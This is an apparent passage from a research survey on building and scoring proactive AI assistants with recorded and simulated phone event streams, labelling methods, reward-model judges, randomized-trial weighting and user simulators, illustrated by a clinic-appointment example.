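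The training set has 6,790 events in 136 scenarios, or about 50 per scenario. The test set has 233 events in 12 scenarios, generated to reflect the contexts the researchers had recorded. An assistant takes part while the gym generates the training events, and a reward model trained on human judgements simulates the user's approval. If the simulated user accepts a proposal, the gym generates events in which the assistant carries it out. Parts of the training stream therefore depend on which assistant the researchers used.

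Nathani and colleagues, who built PARE with working simulated apps, object that the gym can't track state because these events only describe outcomes and no software can execute them. This is slightly too strong, because GPT-4o does update a state after every event in step 6. But that state is only text, and nothing forces the next event to agree with it. The clinic's call could still ring through Do Not Disturb, as it could in LogToPersona, because there is no phone software to silence it.

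### Generating inside a simulated phone

The remedy is to let a language model choose what the user does and let ordinary software work out what happens. *SenWorld* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for 16 personas who share one simulated day in Beijing. The researchers work at ByteDance, and their simulator uses the company's Doubao 2.0 Lite model.

Each persona has a "brain" and a "body". The brain is the language model, which proposes the next action. The body is a program that stores the persona's physical situation and a fixed list of actions a person can perform. If the action is on the list, a simulated world checks whether it is physically possible, using several kinds of data:

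| Data | Use in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Map | Real places and the distances between them determine where a persona can go |
| Calendar | Official holidays and shifted workdays determine what kind of day it is |
| Weather | Past weather records supply the conditions |
| Network | Wi-Fi access points tied to places determine which networks a phone can detect |

A simulation clock supplies the time. The full state at step t has four parts, S(t) = (W, V, P, D), which stand for the physical world, services such as messaging, the people and their phones. If e(t) is the proposed event, the transition rule is:

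S(t+1) = Δ(S(t), e(t)) if C(S(t), e(t)) = 1

S(t+1) = S(t) if C(S(t), e(t)) = 0

C is the combined check, which returns 1 for a valid event and 0 for an invalid one. Δ is the code that computes an event's consequences. If a proposed event is invalid, the state stays the same and the simulator checks the next proposal against it.

Suppose that the user in the clinic example has turned on Do Not Disturb at 09:05 and is about to leave home. The model might first propose a café that it has made up, and then the clinic itself:

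| | Rejected event | Accepted event |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal at 10:02 | Go to the Lakeside Café next to the clinic | Go to the clinic |
| Body's check | Travelling is a permitted action | Travelling is a permitted action |
| World's check | The map has no such café | The clinic exists and is 19 minutes away |
| C | 0 | 1 |
| State afterwards | At home, Do Not Disturb on | At the clinic from 10:21, Do Not Disturb on |
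| Device events | None | The location leaves home and later changes to the clinic, and the phone detects the clinic's Wi-Fi |

When the front desk calls at 10:31, the simulated phone would check its Do Not Disturb setting and silence the call without using the language model. Zhou and colleagues' list of phone states includes the battery, screen, open app, notifications and audio, but not Do Not Disturb. A builder would have to add the setting, along with exceptions such as repeated calls. If the builder forgot an exception, the simulator would be wrong every time that exception applied, whereas a model writing free text might sometimes get it right.

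Personas call each other through a shared phone directory, so a call from one arrives on the other's phone. The scenario's configuration can supply messages from outsiders, which is probably how the clinic's call would enter the stream.

The checks can't filter out actions that are possible but unlikely. In the published run, one married couple produced 69% of the dialogue, while nine of the 16 personas talked to nobody. One persona stopped to reflect 244 times. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the model can behave repetitively or implausibly within the rules. They didn't run the simulation without the checks, so it isn't clear how much the checks improve the result.

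The run produced 4,036 accepted events, but some are conversations between people in the same room. The exported phone databases contain 336 contacts, messages, calls, alarms, notes and calendar entries, or 21 per person. To get a fuller stream, a builder would have to add changes of screen, app and network from the simulator's snapshots, which are stored copies of the full state that also later supply pointers to the correct answers. Zhou and colleagues say every accepted event produces a snapshot, but the run has only 611, so many events evidently share one. Finding the phone's exact state at a given time, such as 10:31, might therefore mean starting from the last snapshot before it and applying the events logged since. Outside researchers can't try this on the original data because company policy prevents its release.

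### Running the same day twice

SenWorld, like ARE, fixes its random seed, the number from which a program derives its random choices, so its own code is repeatable. The seed doesn't control the language model, which may run on another company's servers with its own version, settings and retries.

Setting the model's temperature to zero, as Zhou and colleagues do, makes it always pick the most probable next token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that the output can still differ between runs. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the sum. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference this small can change which one the model picks.

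*The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gives the usual reason why the order of additions can change when the prompt doesn't. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch can affect how the hardware groups its additions. The simulated user's choice between walking and taking a taxi could therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment. If the user walks and arrives late, the clinic calls while they are still in the street, and the rest of the day changes too.

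Providers also change their hosted models, so *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, treats rerunning a prompt a month later as a new experiment. Someone who controls the server can repeat a run exactly. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes ways to make a model's arithmetic independent of the batch, though they slow the model somewhat.

Storing the model's responses is usually easier. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that computes a hash of each request, a short code that identifies its exact content, and saves the response under that code. When the same request comes up in a rerun, the system returns the saved response without calling the model. A strict mode compares each new event with the original and stops at the first difference, which exposes code that depends on something unrecorded, such as the real time of day. SenWorld also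 saves every response from a persona's brain, so its researchers can recheck the run without the model.

A tester who only wants to replay a finished stream needs just the stored events. Saved model responses help when someone reruns the simulation itself, perhaps after correcting a rule, but only up to the first changed request. If the builder adds a missing exception and the clinic's call now rings, the model's next prompt mentions a ringing phone. No saved response matches that prompt, so the rest of the morning needs a live model. *Chronicle* (2026), a tool for testing AI agents, supports partial reruns like this, running chosen steps live and taking the others from the record.

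### Leaving the sensor readings to an algorithm

Language models are slow and unreliable at generating thousands of step counts. *ESL-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one only for the parts of a person's history that need words, and calculates the rest. Its 100 synthetic users have histories averaging about 1,200 days.

For each user, the model writes a health profile, a plan in phases of a few months, and occasional life events such as a cold or a new jogging routine. A weekly cap keeps these events sparse. The model also specifies which measurements each event affects, how strongly, and how fast the effect builds up and fades. An algorithm then calculates every daily reading:

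reading = baseline + weekday effect + φ × (yesterday's deviation) + event effects + noise

Yesterday's deviation is the gap between yesterday's reading and this user's normal reading for that weekday. The factor φ is at least 0 and below 1, so a bad day carries over partly into the next. The noise is shared among related measurements, which makes them rise and fall together. Finally, the program keeps each reading within a plausible range and limits how much it can change in one day.

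Suppose jogging eventually lowers a user's resting heart rate by 4 beats per minute, with a build-up time of ten days and a fade-out time of 14 days. Jogging alone lowers the rate by 2 beats after five days and 3.8 after ten. A week after the user stops jogging, a reduction of 0.9 beats remains. The effects of overlapping events add up, but a soft cap limits the total. With the cap at 6 beats, two such events at full strength would lower the heart rate by 5.2 beats instead of 8.

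None of these readings or events come from a real person. The researchers compared overall distributions with published reference values, and clinicians reviewed a sample of the effects. The design mixes two ways of inventing data and has an advantage over recorded logs because the cause of every change is known. For the same reason, an assistant that finds that jogging lowers this user's heart rate has only recovered a number the model generated.

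About 10% of the readings are missing, but these gaps are also invented, and each has a stated reason. This makes the data much tidier than the phone logs of the American teenagers who used AWARE. One reading a day is also too coarse for an assistant that has to choose when to speak. A builder could divide the work in the same way over shorter intervals, for instance by having a model decide when the user walks to the clinic and an algorithm fill in the steps.

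### Adding generated days to recorded ones

*Act2Intention* does contain real behaviour, from the 90 people whose phones a manufacturer logged. Whenever a participant switched apps, a dialogue box asked them to describe briefly what they wanted to do. These stated intentions, together with the actions that followed, form the recorded part of the dataset. Models produced the other two parts:

| Subset | Persona | Intentions | Actions | Number of intentions |
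|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | A model's summary of a real participant's log | Participants wrote them | Participants performed them | 13,149 |
| RG | The same summaries | A model wrote them | A model performed them | 17,678 |
| GG | A model's invention, based on other personas | A model wrote them | A model performed them | 41,684 |

Only 18% of the 72,511 intentions come from real people. Even the "real" personas were inferred by a model from the participants' logs, because the researchers had no access to the participants' age, gender or background.

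Although the user is fictional, the generated actions are better grounded in real app behaviour than the events in ProactiveBench. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model that operates screens, carried out each intention in an Android emulator, which is software that behaves like a phone. When the model tapped a button, the app responded and the researchers saved the resulting screen.

The intentions are less convincing. In one published example, a generated user opens the shopping app Etsy at 17:10 to search for coffee mugs costing $5 to $20, sort them by highest price and put the third one in the cart. This reads more like an instruction for testing software, because few people decide to buy the third result before seeing it. Ten students rated 30 segments from each subset for realism without knowing the source. Their average ratings out of 5 were 4.19 for RR, 3.91 for RG and 3.55 for GG.

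Two automatic filters reduced 73,640 generated intentions to 59,362. The first removed sequences that didn't fit the persona, and the second removed those where the final screen didn't show that the user had reached the goal. As a result, nearly every user in the generated subsets succeeds. This makes sense for teaching a model to complete tasks, but real users get stuck, open the wrong app or give up on a form halfway, and an assistant could be useful at those moments.

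The researchers use the generated subsets only for training. All test data come from RR. They consist of the last 20% of the records from 80 participants and a selection of records from the other ten, whose data are not used in training. A model might therefore learn wrong patterns from unrealistic generated days, but those days can't make the test easier.

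## Deciding what the assistant should have done

A stream can test an assistant only when its events have reference labels. A log of the clinic morning shows that the user turned on Do Not Disturb at 09:05 and that the clinic's call at 10:31 made no sound. It doesn't show whether the user would have wanted an alert, because no assistant was there to offer one, so someone has to work out the label afterwards. The designer of a generated stream can choose the label first, by deciding that the 10:31 call will matter, storing "intervene" for that moment, and having a model write the morning around it. That label is certain only because the designer chose it, and a real person in the café might have disagreed.

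### Asking the users

The most direct source of labels is the phone's user. For *FingerTip 20K*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 95 Android users in mainland China for a month. Before doing something on their phone, participants could open a research app, write their intent in one sentence and choose the kind of place they were in, such as a home, office or medical institution. They then carried out the task while the app recorded screenshots and actions. The collection has 21,437 of these episodes in 506 apps, or seven to eight per person per day.

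In the test, an assistant has to predict the user's sentence from their profile, the time, the kind of place and their last 20 intents. A judge model decides whether the prediction and the sentence mean the same thing.

| Who predicted | Matched the user's intent |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.2% |
| Qwen-QVQ-Max, the best general model tested in 2025 | 12.8% |
| A small model trained on 16,000 of the episodes | 26.0% |
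| People other than the users, on 400 episodes | 30.3% |

The human score suggests that the context often doesn't contain the answer, so 12.8% is less poor than it looks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, have since reached 26.5% by looking up similar episodes in the training data. Their assistant also saw two screenshots of what the user was starting to do, the first of which usually reveals the app.

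Much of the success comes from knowing people's habits. Given three screenshots, GPT-4.1 matched 9.9% of intents when it also had the person's last 20 intents and 4.3% when it had none. This kind of test is therefore of little use for events with no precedent in anyone's history, such as a clinic moving a doctor to another building on the day of the appointment.

The sentences are also incomplete as reference labels. Participants logged only moments when they wanted to do something, so the collection has no moments when the assistant should have stayed silent, and the test can't penalise an assistant that makes suggestions constantly. Participants also may not have wanted help with what they logged. Someone who writes that they want to order lunch may be happy to order it themselves. And nobody can write down an intent about something they haven't noticed, such as a call. *Act2Intention*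 also relies on intentions that participants described themselves, so it misses these unnoticed events too.

*GUIDE* (2026) provides more direct evidence of when users want help by using screen recordings of people who talk while they work. Its annotation prompt is used to find moments when a user expresses confusion or uncertainty, or asks for something. This can reveal a need that the user never acts on, but few people narrate their phone use in public places such as waiting rooms.

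### Asking annotators

Outsiders can label the moments that users overlook. For ProactiveStream, Li and colleagues had three team members label every event independently, without seeing what any assistant had decided. A language model had first put likely opportunities at the front of the queue. The three then reviewed one another's labels and settled their differences. For each event, they could use everything earlier in the same stream, including events that an assistant with a limited memory would have lost. Their rule was:

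y = 1 if and only if (A = 1 or B = 1) and N = 1

Here y = 1 means "intervene". A is 1 if the current event alone justifies concrete, timely, feasible and low-risk help. B is 1 if earlier events make the current one an opportunity for such help. N is 1 if the opportunity is new.

In one published example, a project member asked on 23 June 2025 how to reproduce a software crash, but the person who had reported it couldn't reproduce it. A comment on 30 June explained that the crash happens when a user starts scrolling to the next screen and goes back before the scroll has finished. The label for that comment is "intervene" because someone can now test for the fault. Without the earlier unanswered request, the comment would be much more ordinary.

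N prevents one opportunity from counting several times. The annotators mark the first moment when help is clearly justified. After that, the correct response is silence unless the evidence gets stronger, the useful help changes or the problem returns. N is the same for every assistant, regardless of what it has already said, so late help counts as two errors, one for missing the first moment and one for speaking later, even if the help would still have been useful.

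The table shows results for Li and colleagues' own assistant with three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, from weakest to strongest. The last column, calculated from the label counts, is for an assistant that speaks at every event.

| Streams and measure | Luna | Terra | Sol | Always intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity: F1 | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.6% | 40.1% |
| Activity: false-positive rate | 46.1% | 39.4% | 34.4% | 100% |
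| Home: F1 | 58.6% | 64.4% | 69.3% | 20.9% |
| Home: false-positive rate | 10.3% | 9.1% | 7.5% | 100% |
| Code: F1 | 55.4% | 60.3% | 66.4% | 21.3% |
| Code: false-positive rate | 18.1% | 14.9% | 11.8% | 100% |

Stronger models do better everywhere. The activity scores are less impressive than they look, because a quarter of the events in those streams are labeled "intervene", so an assistant that intervenes at every event already scores 40.1%. Even Sol intervenes in about a third of the moments in those streams when it should stay silent.

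All these scores depend on whose judgement produced the labels. Li and colleagues tested this by asking a separate team of three to relabel 150 consecutive events from one stream of each kind. They then scored the same recorded decisions, made with Luna, against both sets:

| | Activity | Home | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Intervene" in the earlier labels | 36 | 28 | 24 |
| "Intervene" in the new labels | 27 | 15 | 34 |
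| "Intervene" in both | 23 | 15 | 18 |
| F1 on the earlier labels | 42.6% | 68.7% | 57.6% |
| F1 on the new labels | 42.5% | 55.6% | 47.4% |

The teams gave the same label to 91% of the home events, but the second team rejected 13 of the 28 interventions that the first had marked. F1 fell by 13 points, more than the gap between Luna and Sol on the full set of home streams. For code, the second team also found 16 opportunities that were missing from the earlier labels.

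Whether a restless night justifies a gentle check-in is partly a matter of taste, so labellers will inevitably disagree on some cases. The three models may well rank in the same order under different labellers, since all are scored against the same labels, but Li and colleagues rescored only one assistant, so they did not test this. A lead of two or three points is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

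Recordings of a human helper can also be used to decide when help was due. *FLUID* (2026) uses 115 sessions in which an instructor guides someone through a task. Annotators link each of the instructor's interventions to the speech, actions or task state that supports it. They also record when that evidence first appeared and the window in which the intervention should begin, so an assistant doesn't have to match the instructor's exact timing. These labels are based on what a helper did, but an instructor is expected to speak up, and phone logs rarely include a helper whose interventions could be labeled in this way.

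### Inferring the need from behaviour

Labels can also come from what the user goes on to do. Tang and colleagues, for example, treat a visit to a chatbot as a sign that the user wanted help. Li, Jia and colleagues built a more elaborate procedure for ProCodeBench, the benchmark they made from their recordings of programmers:

1. A language model reads 50 operations at a time. It marks where each intent seems to begin and end, and describes it in a sentence.
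2. A rule keeps the intents that involve substantial code edits or an explicit request to an AI assistant. A language model then checks that each remaining segment is coherent and fits its description.
3. Two experts correct the descriptions and restore good candidates that the filters removed.

In one example, a programmer copies a note about retrying failed requests, writes a function that retries them, and opens the files that make the requests. The assistant receives these operations and has to predict the label, a sentence saying that the programmer wants to use the new function in those files.

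The procedure turned 4.63 million operations into 5,492 labelled samples, about one for every 840 operations. The filter is more likely to keep work that changed something. A programmer who spent an afternoon reading unfamiliar code without changing anything might have needed help badly, but would probably have produced no label unless the experts restored one. Li, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that intent can't be observed directly and that their procedure may miss intents where help would have been valuable.

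In *Deep Personalization* (2026), a model describes what is on the screen and predicts whether the user needs support. If the user's later behaviour shows that the prediction was wrong, a prompt instructs the model to rewrite the description to fit the corrected label, without inventing anything or mentioning the correction. Rewriting the description this way is sensible for improving an assistant's memory, but risky for building a test stream. Even if every detail in the new description was on the screen at the time, later events influenced which ones the model emphasised. A builder should keep the original description in the event and store the corrected label separately.

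### Fixing the answer in advance

Generated streams avoid much of this guesswork when the question is about a fact. In SenWorld, Zhou and colleagues choose a record on a simulated phone and build a request around it from a template. A language model may help with the wording but does not determine the answer. The label is the name of a database table and the ID of the record. For a request to return the clinic's call, the label would identify one row of the call history. The assistant passes if it selects that row, which a simple program can check without a judge model.

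The researchers ran 717 such cases, drawn from the phones of all 16 personas, against a smartphone assistant already in commercial use. The assistant got 709 right, or 98.9%.

| Record to be found | Cases | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Call history | 77 | 5 |
| Text messages | 209 | 3 |
| Contacts, calendar, notes and alarms | 431 | 0 |

Most of the failed requests identified the record by whether the user had sent or received a message, or by a person's relationship to the user, such as wife or son. Requests that depended on a relationship failed in 3 of 75 cases. Difficulty ratings did not predict the failures, since six of the eight were on cases marked easy.

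The assistant had already passed the company's existing test set, which was built from real users' data and had caught none of these eight faults. This is good evidence that generated data can expose faults that a recorded set misses, but weaker evidence that it is better at finding them, because a few hundred new requests about real phones might also have exposed some failures. A loosely worded request may also have fitted two records, in which case a reasonable answer would count as wrong.

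All 717 cases are requests, so they test whether the assistant finds the right record after the user has spoken. A pointer can identify the clinic's call as the one at 10:31, but it can't show whether the assistant should have overridden Do Not Disturb to announce it, because no table on the phone stores that answer. Zhou and colleagues likewise exclude subjective judgements from their claim.

A designer can still choose an answer to the subjective question. In *ProactBench* (2026), a test of whether chatbots notice unstated needs, a planning model writes the scoring criteria before the tested model replies, so the criteria can't be changed to suit the reply. But they are still a model's opinion of what a user would appreciate. The researchers say the test still needs preference data from real users to show when they welcome initiative.

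### Training a model to judge

A stored label can record that the assistant should speak, but not whether a particular suggestion is good. For ProactiveBench, Lu and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to judge suggestions by predicting whether people would accept or reject them.

Nine language models proposed tasks for each event, and the five proposals closest to one another in meaning were kept. Three annotators decided by majority vote whether to accept or reject each proposal, and they could reject all five if the events gave no sign that the user needed anything. This produced 1,760 entries. The judge, a version of Meta's small open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B, was trained on 1,640 of them and tested on the other 120. Keeping only similar proposals probably left out the most unusual ideas, so the judge had less chance to learn how people react to them.

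The reward model reached an F1 of 91.8% against the annotators' majority decisions. The published percentages correspond to 30 test cases of each of four kinds:

| Situation, according to the annotators | Reward model agreed | GPT-4o agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Help needed, assistant silent | 24 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| No help needed, assistant silent | 26 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Help needed, assistant made a good proposal | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
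| No help needed, assistant made a proposal | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

GPT-4o approved of whatever the assistant had done in 119 of the 120 cases, so it is useless as a judge here. Training on human decisions fixed most of this problem, but all ten of the reward model's errors involve silence. The reward model is therefore better at recognising a bad suggestion than at deciding whether the assistant was right to say nothing, and this weakness matters because the assistant should stay silent most of the time.

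The model can replace annotators when a researcher needs thousands of quick judgments on written proposals like those it was trained on. Researchers still use it this way, and Liu and colleagues used it to judge assistants built on models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. However, its training examples date from 2024 and include no proposals from models of that generation. A subtle suggestion from a current model may be unlike anything the annotators saw.

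The reward model can't stand in for the user whose day is being interrupted. The annotators judged written accounts of events and had nothing at stake. The scoring can also ignore the effort of reading suggestions. When Lu and colleagues let GPT-4o offer up to three suggestions at once and counted a success if the reward model accepted any of them, F1 rose from 64.6% to 77.7%, but a real user would have had to read them all. Replacing the reward model with a user simulator doesn't solve this either, since acceptance can depend on which model plays the user. When Nathani and colleagues changed that model in PARE, the share of one assistant's proposals that were accepted fell from 79.8% to 49.5%.

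### The clinic morning under each method

Suppose that no assistant was running that morning, and that the user noticed the missed call at 10:50 and rang the clinic back. The methods would probably label the main events like this:

| Event | User's own note | Annotators | Inference from behaviour | Record pointer | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:05: Do Not Disturb goes on | Wants to silence the phone | Stay silent | Wants to silence the phone | None | Accepts silence |
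| 10:21: arrival at the clinic | None | Could go either way | None | None | Depends on the offer |
| 10:31: silenced call | None | Intervene | None | The call's record | Accepts an alert |
| 10:32: voicemail | None | Stay silent | None | None | Might accept another alert |
| 10:50: user rings back | Wants to call the clinic | Stay silent | Wants to call the clinic | The call's record | Might accept an offer to dial |

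The sharpest disagreement is about timing. The user's notes and the inference from behaviour both place the need at 10:50, when the user acts on it. An assistant that offered to dial at that moment would score a hit, though the user was about to dial anyway. An assistant that alerted the user at 10:31 would get no credit, and a strict scorer might count the alert as a false alarm. If the user had never noticed the call, neither method would produce a label for it, even though the user would have needed the alert more.

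Annotators can mark 10:31 because they consider what the user didn't know. The call alone might leave A at 0, but the earlier events set B to 1. At 10:32, the opportunity is no longer new, so the label returns to silence. Even this is debatable, because a voicemail transcript that names the other building would change the useful help from "call them back" to "go next door".

Annotators would probably disagree about the offer at 10:21, as they did about the gentle check-ins. Some would see it as a sensible precaution, and others as an interruption about a call that might never come. An annotator who marked the offer could still mark a second intervention at 10:31, because an alert about a real call is different help from an offer to let calls through.

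The reward model has no fixed answer for any of these events because it evaluates a specific proposal. It might accept a short offer at 10:21 but reject a vague one. The pointer always identifies the same record when the user asks about the call, but it does not indicate when the assistant should speak.

To test the 10:31 alert, a builder could take the timing from annotators and use a pointer to check that the alert refers to the right call. Events such as the 10:21 arrival are better scored separately, because their scores may depend more on who wrote the labels than on the assistant.

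## How users would have reacted to the assistant

A reference label for 10:31 records what the assistant should have done, but not what the user would have done next. If the user had accepted an offer at 10:21 to let the clinic's calls ring, the silenced call would not be the only stored event that no longer fits:

| Time | Stored stream | If the user had accepted the offer |
|---|---|---|
| 10:31 | Do Not Disturb silences the clinic's call | The phone rings and the user answers |
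| 10:32 | A voicemail arrives | No voicemail |
| 10:36 | The location is still the clinic's café | The location moves to the other building |
| 10:50 | The user rings the clinic back | The user is with the doctor |

When a recording is replayed, the assistant still receives the voicemail even if it remembers arranging for the call to ring. The voicemail then makes no sense, and any decision the assistant makes about it is a response to events that its offer would have prevented.

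### What a fixed stream can still measure

Until the assistant first acts, it has changed nothing, so the stored events are the ones it would have received on the live phone. Testers can use a fixed stream to measure when an assistant would first act and what it would propose. To score later decisions, they have to assume that its earlier interventions had no effect. That assumption is reasonable for a reminder that the user swipes away, but not for help that changes a setting, a journey or a call.

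The user in a replayed recording also can't react to the assistant. If an assistant suggests a walk in ProactiveStream, it will remember the suggestion, but it will see a walk only if the person happened to take one when the data was recorded in 2015. After six weeks of this, an assistant that learns from reactions could reasonably conclude that the person doesn't want suggestions and stop making them, so the test's design would lower its recall.

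The same problem limits what researchers can learn about parts of an assistant. Li and colleagues rescored their assistant's proposals on the GitHub streams from before the filter for repeats, and precision was 36.7%, compared with 40.1% after the filter. But they kept all later states as they were in the filtered run, and note that only a new run could show how an assistant without the filter would behave.

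Tests on a fixed stream can't measure how much an assistant helps or annoys users, or how it changes their behaviour. The false-positive rate is a proxy for annoyance, but a real user who gets five needless alerts by Wednesday may switch the assistant off, while the replay continues to Friday. Li and colleagues also say that benefit to the user and the burden of interruptions need to be measured in actual use.

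All of this applies to generated streams as well as recorded ones. Once a generated day is saved, its user can't react to the assistant any more than a recorded user can. Unlike with a recording, the builder of a generated stream can return to the saved state at 10:21 and have the model write a new continuation, but that continuation is only a model's guess at how the user would have reacted.

### Logs in which chance decided

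Some recorded logs contain real reactions because a system was already intervening when researchers collected them. But such systems usually intervene selectively. If a system suggests walks mainly on sunny afternoons, researchers can't tell whether people walked because of the suggestion or the sun. HeartSteps, the walking trial behind part of ProactiveStream, avoids this problem by randomizing when it suggests walks.

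Qian, Walton and colleagues (2022), in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*, explain the design. The five daily decision points, 210 per participant over the whole trial, fell at times that participants had chosen around commuting, lunch, mid-afternoon and the evening. At each one, the app made a random choice:

| Option | Probability |
|---|---|
| Suggest a walk of two to five minutes | 0.3 |
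| Suggest one or two minutes of movement to break up sitting | 0.3 |
| Send nothing | 0.4 |

The researchers first aimed for two suggestions a day. In a pilot, people missed about one a day because they had left their phone in a bag or coat, so the team raised the average to three. The outcome was the number of steps people took in the next 30 minutes. A window of five or even 15 minutes might have ended before people could act, and over an hour, other walking could have hidden the effect.

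Because the probabilities are known, a researcher can estimate how a different assistant would have done without running it on anyone. The method is called inverse probability weighting. The researcher shows the assistant the context at each decision point, keeps the rows where it makes the same choice as the trial, and divides each outcome by the probability of that choice:

V = (1/n) × Σ m(i) × y(i) / p(i)

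Here n is the number of rows, and y(i) is the outcome of row i. The trial made its choice in row i with probability p(i), and m(i) is 1 if the assistant makes the same choice and 0 if it doesn't. V estimates what the average outcome would have been if the assistant had made the choices.

Four invented rows show the arithmetic. To keep it simple, the two kinds of suggestion count as one, with a probability of 0.6.

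| Context | Trial's choice | p | Steps in 30 minutes | Assistant's choice | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At home, still, dry weather | Suggest | 0.6 | 300 | Suggest | 300 / 0.6 = 500 |
| At work, mid-afternoon | Stay silent | 0.4 | 100 | Stay silent | 100 / 0.4 = 250 |
| At home, raining | Suggest | 0.6 | 240 | Stay silent | 0 |
| At work, lunchtime | Stay silent | 0.4 | 180 | Suggest | 0 |

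V is (500 + 250) / 4, or 187.5 steps. Dividing each kept row's steps by the probability of the trial's action corrects for the rows that drop out. Suppose a person would take 100 steps after silence, and the assistant would stay silent. The trial stays silent 40% of the time, and each of those rows counts as 100 / 0.4 = 250 steps. The other 60% count as zero, so the average is 0.4 × 250 = 100 steps, the number the person would take.

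On the same rows, an assistant that always suggests something scores 225, and one that never does scores 175. These figures mean little with so few rows. If the person in the second row had taken 200 steps instead of 100, the tested assistant would have scored 250 and beaten both. Using steps as the outcome also favors assistants that keep making suggestions, because it doesn't account for the annoyance of being interrupted.

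Even a full trial gives fairly noisy results. *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* reports that in the HeartSteps trial of 44 adults, a suggestion added 35 steps to an average of 253. The p-value was 0.06, so the effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The difference between two assistants that agree on nine decisions out of ten would be much smaller, and probably undetectable in a log of this size.

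### When the weighting works

*Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) proved that a closely related method gives unbiased results for news recommendation at Yahoo. The method uses a log of visits in which the site showed articles at random. It keeps a visit if the tested algorithm picks the article that the visitor saw, and discards it otherwise. With K equally likely articles, about one visit in K is kept, so a test on T visits needs a log of about K × T visits. The results agreed well with those from live traffic.

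The proof assumes that visits are independent, which is plausible for millions of strangers on a news site but much less so for one person's phone. In HeartSteps, suggestions added 167 steps at the start of the study, and the effect then shrank. The weighted estimate therefore describes a single decision by the new assistant for someone who already receives about three suggestions a day. Qian and colleagues define the trial's effects the same way and call them causal excursion effects. People might be more willing to listen to an assistant that made only one suggestion a week.

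A whole day of the assistant's decisions can be judged only from a day when the trial's choices happened to match all five of them. If the assistant would make two suggestions and stay silent three times, the chance of a match is 0.6² × 0.4³, or 2.3%. For all 210 decision points, the chance is practically zero.

The trial must also have had some chance of taking the action that the assistant chooses. HeartSteps never sent a suggestion when sensors indicated that the person was driving, was already walking or had been active in the last 90 seconds. It also sent none when participants had turned suggestions off, which they could do for one, two, four or eight hours. The probability of a suggestion at these moments was zero, so the log has no row that matches an assistant's decision to send one. The clinic morning presents the same problem, because the user has asked for quiet. To find out whether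 interrupting the user helps, researchers would need a trial that lets some silenced calls through at random, with participants who had agreed to this beforehand.

The log has to include the probability that applied at each decision. This was easy in HeartSteps, where the probabilities were fixed. In its successor, described in *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, an algorithm adapts the probabilities of both kinds of suggestion to each participant, so the log has to store them row by row.

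Finally, the assistant's intervention has to match the one people reacted to in the trial. The trial's messages were short prompts tailored to place, weather and time. If a language model writes a more persuasive message, or one that mentions the user's bad knee, the recorded steps are little help in predicting how the user would respond.

The choice of participants also matters. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* reuses the HeartSteps log and excludes participants who never interacted with the app, leaving 27 people. In a test of assistants, the same filter would remove the users most likely to ignore the assistant.

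ProactiveStream leaves out the random suggestions and the later steps, so a researcher would have to take both from the trial's records and use them only for scoring.

### A simulated user who can refuse

The other approach is to replace the stored reactions with a user simulator, a language model that plays the user and responds during the test. Li, Chu and colleagues warned against simulators because their errors end up in the result. But a simulator can respond to interventions that no trial included, and the day can continue from its response.

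In PARE, from Nathani and colleagues, the user model moves first in every turn, one app screen at a time. It receives shortened notifications, as on a real phone, while the assistant receives the full text. The assistant can read data in any app, then either waits or sends a proposal. The user model gets the options to accept or reject only when a proposal is pending. If it accepts, the assistant carries out the task, and a program checks at the end whether the apps are in the right state. A run lasts at most ten turns.

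PARE has no app for phone calls, so in a PARE version of the clinic morning, the front desk would need to send a message instead. That version would also need a Do Not Disturb setting. If the simulated user accepted the assistant's 10:21 offer, the message would get through at 10:31, and the user could walk to the other building.

Nathani and colleagues tested seven models on the 143 scenarios, four times each, with GPT-5-mini simulating the user. The simulated user accepted 78.2% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's proposals, the highest rate of any model, and Claude reached the user's goal in 42.0% of runs. It succeeded at least once in 60.8% of scenarios but all four times in only 18.2%. Qwen 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a phone, had 63.7% of its proposals accepted and succeeded in 18.5% of runs. It evidently made many good offers that it then failed to carry out, which a test of decisions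 alone would miss. These models are all from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current assistants can do.

The simulated user can also leave a proposal pending and look for more information, for instance by opening the email it refers to. This happened with 17.8% of Claude's proposals and 74.7% of those from Gemma 3 4B, the weakest model. Nathani and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the assistant made the proposal too early, a useful distinction that is lost with a plain label. In most of these cases, though, the run reached its turn limit before the user decided.

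Changing the user model affects success as well as acceptance. On 50 of the scenarios, Nathani and colleagues paired four assistants with three user models:

| Assistant | GPT-5-mini as user | Claude 4.5 Sonnet as user | Qwen 3 4B as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet: accepted | 79.8% | 49.5% | 80.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet: succeeded | 45.5% | 26.0% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5: accepted | 70.7% | 34.7% | 77.0% |
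| GPT-5: succeeded | 37.0% | 25.0% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash: accepted | 68.0% | 32.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash: succeeded | 35.0% | 26.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B: accepted | 61.6% | 23.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 3 4B: succeeded | 20.0% | 13.5% | 11.5% |

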